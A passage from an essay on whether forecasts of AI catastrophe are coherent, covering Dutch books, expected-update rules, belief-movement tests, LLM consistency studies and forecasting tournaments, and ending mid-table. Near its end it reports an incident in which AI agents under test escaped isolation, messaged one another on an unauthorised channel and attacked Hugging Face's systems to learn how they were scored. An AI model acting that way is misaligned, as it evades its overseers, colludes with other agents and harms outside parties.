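Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI systems with ten rules, which include most of these.

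The rules can also show what a person's forecasts imply about questions they haven't answered. Someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to superintelligence by 2100 and 0.3 to catastrophe by 2100 can't consistently give catastrophe by 2100 a probability above 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33, conditional on superintelligence arriving by then. They also can't consistently agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, unless they expect the deaths to come after 2100.

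### A forecaster who contradicts himself

The most useful check for p(doom) is whether a person's conditional forecasts reproduce the total. Imagine a forecaster who gives superintelligence by 2100 a probability of 0.7. He puts human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.9 if superintelligence arrives by then, and at 0.01 if it doesn't. When someone asks for his overall probability of extinction by AI by 2100, he says 0.9. But his other answers imply:

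P(extinction) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.633

The total is an average of 0.9 and 0.01, weighted by how likely superintelligence is, so it can reach 0.9 only if superintelligence is certain. He has probably answered the unconditional question with his conditional forecast.

If he traded on his own numbers, he would lose money. Suppose he can buy and sell tickets that each pay a dollar if some event happens. He gives extinction by AI a probability of 0.9, so he should be willing to buy a ticket on it for 90 cents. He should also be willing to sell a ticket on "superintelligence arrives and AI causes extinction" for 63 cents, and one on "AI causes extinction without superintelligence" for 0.3 cents. These trades leave him 26.7 cents down. If AI causes extinction, he receives a dollar from the ticket he bought and owes a dollar on exactly one of the tickets he sold. If it doesn't, none of the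 tickets pays out, so he loses 26.7 cents either way.

His forecasts imply that 63 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar only if superintelligence arrives and AI causes extinction, although he never named that price. He puts extinction at 0.9 if superintelligence arrives, so he must think 90 cents is fair for a one-dollar ticket on extinction that is refunded if superintelligence doesn't arrive. He gives a 0.3 chance that it doesn't arrive, so he must also think 27 cents is fair for a promise to pay 90 cents in that case. Someone who buys the refundable ticket and sells the promise spends 63 cents. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, the refund exactly covers the promised payment, so the two trades together are equivalent to the 63-cent ticket.

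Optimists can fail the same test. Someone might give superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and say that if it does arrive, it would bring a 5 per cent risk of extinction by then. Together, these estimates imply an overall extinction risk of at least 2.5 per cent. If the same person puts the overall risk at one in a thousand, that figure is at least 25 times too low to be consistent with their other estimates.

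### What a Dutch book proves

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure incoherence by the profit that someone betting against a forecaster could guarantee.

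The theorem doesn't show that incoherent people will lose money, because they can refuse to bet, and most of them never meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. Bets on extinction are especially artificial, because nobody would be alive to collect. A sensible person might pay nothing for such a bet, however likely they think extinction is, so the price they would pay doesn't reveal their credence.

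The argument is better understood as using bets to reveal a contradiction that exists whether or not anyone bets. The forecaster values the same payoff at 90 cents when it is described as one ticket and at 63.3 cents when it is split into two, and he can't defend both values.

The argument also doesn't show which of his numbers is wrong. He could lower his overall forecast to 0.633. To keep it at 0.9, he could instead become certain that superintelligence will arrive, or raise his forecast for extinction without superintelligence from 0.01 to 0.9. Even if he became certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, he would still have to raise his forecast for extinction without it to 0.67. Once he sees these options, he will probably prefer to lower the total, but he needs his knowledge of AI to choose.

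Passing a few of the checks doesn't prove that someone is coherent. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who says 50 per cent to every question will pass the checks on opposites, rewording and totals. But they would fail if asked about three outcomes that exclude one another.

### Forecasts that change over time

Coherence also limits how people can expect to change their minds. If a person expects to learn from evidence and reason well about it, their credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they now think each is. Otherwise, they could improve today's forecast by moving it towards that average.

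Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate came to about 5 per cent, has applied this rule to AI risk. In his example, someone is 80 per cent sure that a coming AI model will be "scary smart". Their probability of doom will be 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Today it should therefore be:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

This person's forecasts agree with one another, even though they think they will probably become more worried. The 80% chance of an 8-point rise balances the 20% chance of a 32-point fall, since 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32.

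The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. If someone who puts catastrophe at 10 per cent trusts their future judgement, they can give at most a 20 per cent chance to ever putting it at 50 per cent. They must expect half of the cases in which they reach 50 per cent to end in catastrophe, so if those cases had more than a 20 per cent chance, they alone would put today's credence above 10 per cent. In general, someone with credence p can give a chance of at most p/q to ever reaching a higher credence q. For a fall from p to a lower credence q, the limit is (1 − p)/(1 − q).

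| Credence in catastrophe today | Credence at some later time | Greatest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 in 5 |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |

The third row uses a figure that Carlsmith attributes to David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. Anyone with an estimate that low must be almost sure that no future paper, accident or experiment will persuade them to take even a 0.2 per cent risk seriously. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 per cent requires him to be almost sure that he will never see evidence that gives him substantial hope, such as a convincing method of controlling superintelligence.

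People often break this rule by saying what would change their minds without asking how likely that is to happen. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of doom below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one will, and the sceptic would then put the risk above 1 per cent, their estimate should already be above 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

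Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own forecast. He had given a 65 per cent chance that advanced AI able to plan and act in the world would be developed by 2070, so his overall risk estimate of 5 per cent implied a risk of only about 8 per cent if that happened. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that figure suggested if such systems existed, which was one reason he decided that 5 per cent was too low. He suspects that many people react instinctively to AI only when they can see it, even if they predicted it years earlier.

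This argument depends on trusting one's future reaction. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because they don't expect their later estimate to be reasonable. People could dispute whether fear of a powerful AI would be more like a phobia or good judgement, but Carlsmith generally trusts his future self because he will have seen more evidence by then.

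The limits in the table are also a poor reason to stick to an old forecast. A credence of 0.1 per cent makes a later jump to 10 per cent very unlikely, but the earlier credence may have been wrong. Carlsmith recommends admitting the mistake and moving to the best current estimate. He also warns against reading too much into tiny numbers. Someone asked how likely a potato is to be the next president might answer one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times as high, but only because people can't measure such small credences.

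### When steady drift is reasonable

A person can become a little more worried about AI every year and still have coherent forecasts. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of someone who thinks that AI will cause an apocalypse unless researchers solve alignment first, and that a solution could come at any time. This person should raise their probability of an apocalypse slightly each year that passes without a solution, and lower it sharply if one is found. Critics sometimes tell people whose worry keeps rising to adopt the credence they are heading towards immediately, but in this example that would be a mistake.

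We can add some invented numbers. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance of a solution within ten years, with each year equally likely, and that catastrophe follows if there isn't one. After k years without a solution:

P(catastrophe) = 10 / (20 − k)

If researchers find no solution, the probability rises from 50 per cent to 53 per cent after one year, 67 per cent after five and 91 per cent after nine. But the person shouldn't start at 91 per cent, because researchers have a good chance of finding a solution before then. In the first year, for example, there is a 95 per cent chance that the probability rises to 52.6 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that it falls to zero, so the average is still 50 per cent.

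A steady rise can be reasonable even for someone who expects everything to go well. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an example in which a person in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. They will see a sign after one mile only if there is no waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill them, so they start with an 8 per cent risk of death. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10 per cent, while still expecting to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but probably safe may become more worried as it approaches.

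This defence covers only modest changes. If the person in the boat sees no sign, they need further evidence about the size of the waterfall to conclude that they have a 50 per cent chance of dying. The defence also assumes that they can't hear from upstream how big the waterfall is. If research on current AI systems can show how dangerous later ones will be, people who think the risk is low should expect this research to reassure them and should be surprised by a long series of alarming results.

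A steady rise in someone's credence can also be a sign that they are counting the same evidence several times. One commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of a person who hears several people announce, one after another, that they have started to believe something. If they all rely on the same technical result, each announcement adds less evidence than the one before. A person who raises their credence by the same amount each time will go too far, and the right correction is then to lower it rather than jump ahead. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these explanations is correct, because people rarely publish the full reasoning behind their forecasts.

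### The movement test

It can also be a warning sign if a forecaster keeps changing their mind without becoming any more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for this that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was or what it meant. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be someone's successive credences. The *movement* is the sum of the squared changes:

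movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

The uncertainty in a forecast with probability p can be measured as p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a coherent person who learns from evidence, the expected movement in their forecast (the sum of the squared changes in p) over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once they learn the answer, so the expected movement from start to finish is p₀(1 − p₀) for someone who starts at p₀. This is 0.25 for a starting forecast of 0.5 and 0.0475 for one of 0.95.

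If the average of tomorrow's possible credences is today's credence p, the average squared change is the average of tomorrow's squared credence minus p². When we add up these average squared changes from day to day, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the average of the final squared credence minus p₀², where p₀ is the starting credence. The final credence is either 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change it, and its average is p₀. The expected total of the squared changes is therefore p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀).

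Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate this. At the start, the chance of two heads is 25 per cent. If the coin lands heads then tails, an observer's credence in two heads goes from 25 to 50 to 0 per cent, a movement of 5/16. Two heads also give a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to 0 per cent and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The average over the four equally likely sequences is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

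If a forecaster's p(doom) starts at 50 per cent and alternates between 50 and 70 per cent every month, each change adds 0.04 to her total movement, and twelve changes add 0.48. That is almost twice the 0.25 she should have expected before learning the answer, and she ends the year no more certain than she began. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that she is incoherent, because 0.25 is only an average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent person who starts at 50 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of moving more than about 2.07 in total, and their simulations suggest that the real cut-off is closer to 1.31. She would pass 1.31 after 33 changes and 2.07 after 52.

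People who claim near-certainty should expect their forecasts to move much less. If someone at 95 per cent falls to 65 per cent and then returns, the movement is 0.18, nearly four times the total they should have expected. A coherent person who starts at 95 per cent has at most about a one-in-four chance of moving this much.

A calculation for a specific pattern of forecasts is sometimes stricter than the movement test. Someone whose forecast is 20 per cent can consistently give at most a 2/3 chance that it will ever reach 30 per cent, and from there at most a 7/8 chance that it will ever return to 20. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than half a per cent. The movement would be only 0.20, close to the expected 0.16, so the movement test would miss the problem.

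Showing that someone changes their forecasts too little is much harder. Suppose a politician will lose if he makes any gaffe, and has a tiny chance of making one each day. Every day he avoids one, he becomes slightly more likely to win. Forecasts that track these changes are entirely reasonable, even though the changes are so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. So we can't conclude that a forecaster is incoherent just because her p(doom) has barely moved in ten years. She may think that the decisive evidence will come only at the end.

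In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses the same arithmetic to suggest how often forecasts about AI should change. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and always moves by one percentage point needs an average of 0.25 / 0.01², or 2,500, steps to reach 0 or 100 per cent. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week. But a reader, Lawrence, described a person who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of doom, spread evenly over ten years, and no risk afterwards. If there were no advance warning, this person would lower their credence by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week and make a large change only if doom arrived. The two later agreed that the answer depends on when the evidence comes, and that nobody should aim for a certain number of changes.

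People seem to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their credences moved 20 per cent more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose credences moved a lot on one question also tended to make large revisions on others. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

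*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they probably overreact to each week's announcements and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds.

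### A general factor of doom

A person's forecasts can obey the laws of probability and still be faulty. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, a post for AI Impacts, Heninger warns that people who answer many specific questions about the future may be expressing their overall p(doom) each time instead of thinking about each question separately. Their answers will be suspiciously correlated as a result. He expects the future to be surprisingly bad in some ways and surprisingly manageable in others.

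For example, a pessimist might say that AI companies will probably be reckless, governments will probably do nothing, alignment research will probably fail and the public will probably not care. Each forecast might be right, and they might all be consistent with one another. But if this person has studied alignment for years and barely thought about governments, we shouldn't treat the forecast about governments as independent support for the conclusion. An optimist may be making the same mistake if they expect every technical problem to have an easy solution, every company to behave well and every regulation to be unnecessary.

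A forecaster should give correlated answers if they believe one underlying cause could make several safeguards fail together, as in the example of hard and easy worlds. One way to tell whether the answers instead reflect a general mood is to ask questions on which the forecaster's own theory predicts good news. Someone who thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to overthrow humanity should expect it to be very good at medical research in the meantime. If they also say that AI will never be much use to doctors, they are probably reporting how they feel about AI.

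### How coherent are people and machines?

According to support theory, which *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarises, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more outcomes that cover every possibility add up to more than 1. Checking that someone's p(doom) and their probability of survival add up to 1 is therefore a weak test, since most people would pass it. A better test would be to ask separately about extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, superintelligence that leaves people in charge, and no superintelligence at all, and add up the answers.

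AI language models offer another way to study coherence, because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions without showing it its earlier answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human judgements and those of GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, depart from the laws of probability in similar ways.

Paleka and colleagues asked several models from 2024 about real events and counted an answer as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often failed:

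| Check | Failures on questions from forecasting websites | Failures on questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than what it implies | 27% | 18% |
| A condition times the conditional forecast gives both | 41% | 66% |
| Conditional forecasts reproduce the total | 47% | 45% |

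More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Inconsistency on the fourth check in the table had a correlation of 0.92 with this score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on those from news articles, but for inconsistency on opposites the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the overall relationship may exist because more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate.

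Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed better. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or predict events better. Similarly, a person who changes a forecast from 0.9 to 0.633 only to make the sums work may not have learned anything.

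Newer models still differ widely in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's returns on a sample of stocks. Someone betting against the most coherent model could guarantee a profit of about 0.2 cents for every dollar staked, compared with 20 cents for the least coherent. The models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings for coherence and accuracy were very similar.

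Irrelevant remarks in the question made one model's forecasts far less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The remarks that reduced coherence most included "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a guess of 70 per cent from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting. Even a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70 per cent had a significant effect. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked the same model about all fourteen related events in a single question, the incoherence almost disappeared. People's AI forecasts might also be more coherent if they wrote them all down side by side instead of giving each one in a different interview.

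*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on the rule that our invented forecaster broke. Each model read some records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, it then gave the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the total implied by the parts by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, compared with 26.7 points for the invented forecaster. These were short problems with a known right answer, so the models might do worse on questions about the distant future.

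In all seven models, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two estimates were far apart, its direct answer was usually further from the truth, whereas for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the total built from the parts was worse on average. So when a person's forecasts contradict each other, the more detailed calculation isn't necessarily the right one.

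Language models also break the rule about changes over time. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that models' expected future predictions didn't match their current ones. Further training reduced the mismatch.

### Coherent forecasts can be far apart

Two more invented forecasters both give superintelligence by 2100 a probability of 0.9. The first puts the probability that AI causes extinction by then at 0.95 if superintelligence arrives and 0.05 if it doesn't, for a total of 0.86. The second puts these at 0.001 and 0.0001 respectively, for a total of 0.00091. The first total is more than 900 times the second, but both forecasters pass every check on forecasts made at the same time. They could also pass the checks over time, if neither expects to change their mind by more than the rules allow.

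Even complete certainty can be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone could be sure that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and no one could make a Dutch book against them. They would lose money only when the market opened and prices moved differently. The checks can therefore show that a confident forecaster has contradicted himself, but if he hasn't, we need evidence about the world to judge whether his confidence is justified.

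## Testing extreme forecasts against surveys, tournaments and events

One way to test an extreme forecast is to compare it with other well-informed people's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

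The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Forecasters disagreed far more than the medians suggest. The highest estimate from a superforecaster was a hundred billion times the lowest. At least one AI expert thought extinction nearly certain, but a forecast of 95 per cent is far above most experts' estimates.

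Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. People very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who seek evidence for their existing views, especially when they can't soon be proved wrong. But someone who expects the danger to begin only when AI surpasses humans would also give low forecasts for the next few years and high ones for the century.

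Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, so participants in the tournament also predicted one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction from all causes. Superforecasters in the top fifth gave 0.4 per cent, against 7 per cent in the bottom fifth. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The better predictors may have had a better understanding of their opponents' arguments. But if people tend to assume that others agree with them, anyone with an unusual view will predict the others badly, whether or not the view is correct.

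The experts were also volunteers, and 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Surveys have a similar problem. Only 17 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts approached for its 2022 survey replied. Suppose that those who replied put the probability of extinction at 10 per cent on average, and that the rest would have said 2 per cent (both figures are invented). The average for everyone approached would then be 3.4 per cent, about a third of the survey's figure.

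### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that their answers depended on how it asked the question. In a follow-up with the same sample, it showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

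| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the answers in the third column mean that humanity is less likely to go extinct this century than a particular baby is to become president. The percentages may be just as misleading, since people who think only in whole numbers from 1 to 99 can't express a very small risk. The experiment both changed the format and added examples, so we can't tell which had more effect.

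An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for tournament participants, because most of the experts had thought about the question before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But a smaller effect could still be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 0.38 per cent to about one in 260,000.

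The effect is a good reason to distrust a survey median of a few per cent from people without settled views. It matters less for someone who says 95 per cent after years of work on the subject, since rewording the question is unlikely to change that answer to one in millions.

### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused the change.

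The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worried group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically important areas. The Institute surveyed a newer panel in April and May 2026, and its experts and superforecasters differed little on timing. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

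The 2023 groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

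The two sides also started from different reference classes. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The worried group put more trust in arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

The Institute found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the worried group began its own summary by claiming that survival "requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the worried group's position. The omission was serious because an estimate can move from 6 to 94 per cent depending on whether success or failure is treated as the default.

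### Were the participants right about anything else?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
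|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that. The experts were also too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

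The Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. This removes one argument for the low estimates, that better forecasters are less worried. Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that anyone who used the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually beat experts. The superforecasters did not beat the experts on these questions. But the results don't support the high estimates either, and most of the questions had nothing to do with how a superintelligence would behave.

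### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that if a government restricts people's freedom because of a probability, it has to be able to explain where that probability came from, and they see only three ways to do so.

The most common way to estimate a risk is to use a reference class. For car accidents, the choice of class may change the estimate by about 20 per cent. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

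A forecaster can also use a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often much larger ones occur and how much damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has only personal judgement, which might still deserve trust if it had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show that a forecaster's judgement of small risks is reliable. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same unless it is below 1 per cent, and then reports 1 per cent, even for an event with a one in a million chance.

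The second forecaster is clearly worse, but it would take a very long time to find out from their scores. Let ε be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, in this case 0.01. Only a fraction ε of events are affected, and the error on each is small. Averaged over all events, it costs about ε²/4 on the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and ε³/3 on the Brier score. Luck gives both scores a variance of about 0.1 per event, so the number of forecasts needed to detect an average difference d is roughly:

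N ≈ 0.1 / d²

For the logarithmic score, d is 0.000025 and N is on the order of a hundred million. For the Brier score, d is 0.00000033 and N is about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic tendency to overestimate small risks.

This conclusion is too strong, because it relies on giving the two forecasters different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. The number needed then falls to around a hundred thousand for either score, and only about a thousand of those events need to have probabilities below 1 per cent. Among a thousand such events, the second forecaster would expect ten to happen, but only about five would. A patient researcher could test that, but the test would have to use other rare events, such as floods or bankruptcies, and it would be hard to know whether skill at predicting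 those carries over to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also encourages forecasters to report the higher end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

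The point about scoring is weaker than the others. According to a footnote, the score rewards people for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, while their "true belief" might be closer to the median. But the average is the right figure to use for a decision, as Bates's calculation showed.

### Does this apply to a forecast of 95 per cent?

The calculation about scores concerns people who say 1 per cent when they should say one in a million. A similar problem arises only at the other extreme, for people who never go above 99 per cent. It is much easier to detect that someone says 95 per cent when they should say 50. Suppose someone gives 95 per cent to each of ten independent events and only five of them happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of five or fewer happening would be less than one in ten thousand.

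The objections about past cases and theory apply to a forecast of 95 per cent at least as strongly as to one of 1 per cent. A forecaster can defend 1 per cent as an allowance for arguments they can't rule out, but to defend 95 per cent they need an argument that is very likely to be sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has one. Their suspicions about selection and group loyalty also apply, perhaps more strongly, since people are more likely to make a 95 per cent forecast part of their identity.

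The same objections count against a forecast of 0.01 per cent, which also lacks a reference class, a theory and a track record.

### Two replies

Molly Hickman, who worked on the Institute's studies before joining the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Readers interpret words such as "negligible" differently, while a number makes the disagreement clear and can later count against the person who gave it.

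She also values watching forecasts change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Within a few days, its users put the chance at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while newspapers and magazines published confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but Metaculus users could watch troops gather at a border and had many earlier wars to learn from.

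Hickman's other example shows how easily people make mistakes with small probabilities. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but who also sees a 1 per cent chance of a huge cyberattack by AI that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. By the rule about expected changes of mind, the sceptic's estimate today should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what they said. We can catch this error because the numbers are written down, which supports her case for using them.

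A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, and many people apply it to other laws. But it is about who has to justify a policy, and gives no reason to think the risk is small.

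### Yudkowsky's track record

Some people give weight to Yudkowsky's confidence because he has thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argues that they shouldn't trust his estimates more than those of other intelligent people who have studied the subject at length. He gives several examples of dramatic predictions:

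- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world to arrive no later than 2010.
- In 2001, he apparently thought that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make a breakthrough, after which their AI would rapidly improve itself. AI has since advanced mainly through enormous amounts of computing power and data.

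Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and says that a full survey would look better. He also acknowledges that Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. The nanotechnology forecast resembles Yudkowsky's present one, but its failure is better evidence about his timing than about his conditional claims. The technology didn't arrive when he predicted, so nobody found out whether it would have killed everyone.

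One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a mixed record is to be expected from someone working on new questions, and that most people have no failed predictions of this kind only because they never made bold ones. He also noted that many people who study AI risk have moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the years. Another defender thought that hardly anyone was better to listen to on the subject from about 2004 to 2014. Garfinkel replied that someone can be the first to see a problem without knowing how likely it is to end in disaster, and that a pioneer may even be too attached to the theory.

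The two sides are closer than they sound, because both defenders also think Yudkowsky is overconfident. They would take his arguments seriously but lower his numbers. That seems sensible, and it means his record can't justify moving from "this is a serious danger" to 95 per cent.

Track records don't clearly favour sceptics either. The forecasting group Samotsvety and the combined forecasts on Metaculus have both done very well in public competitions, and they give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster does.

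### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scoring them.

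How much this should change a forecast depends on the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the incident if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, divided by its probability if it isn't. To update a forecast, we convert it into odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 2:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
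|---|---|---|---|
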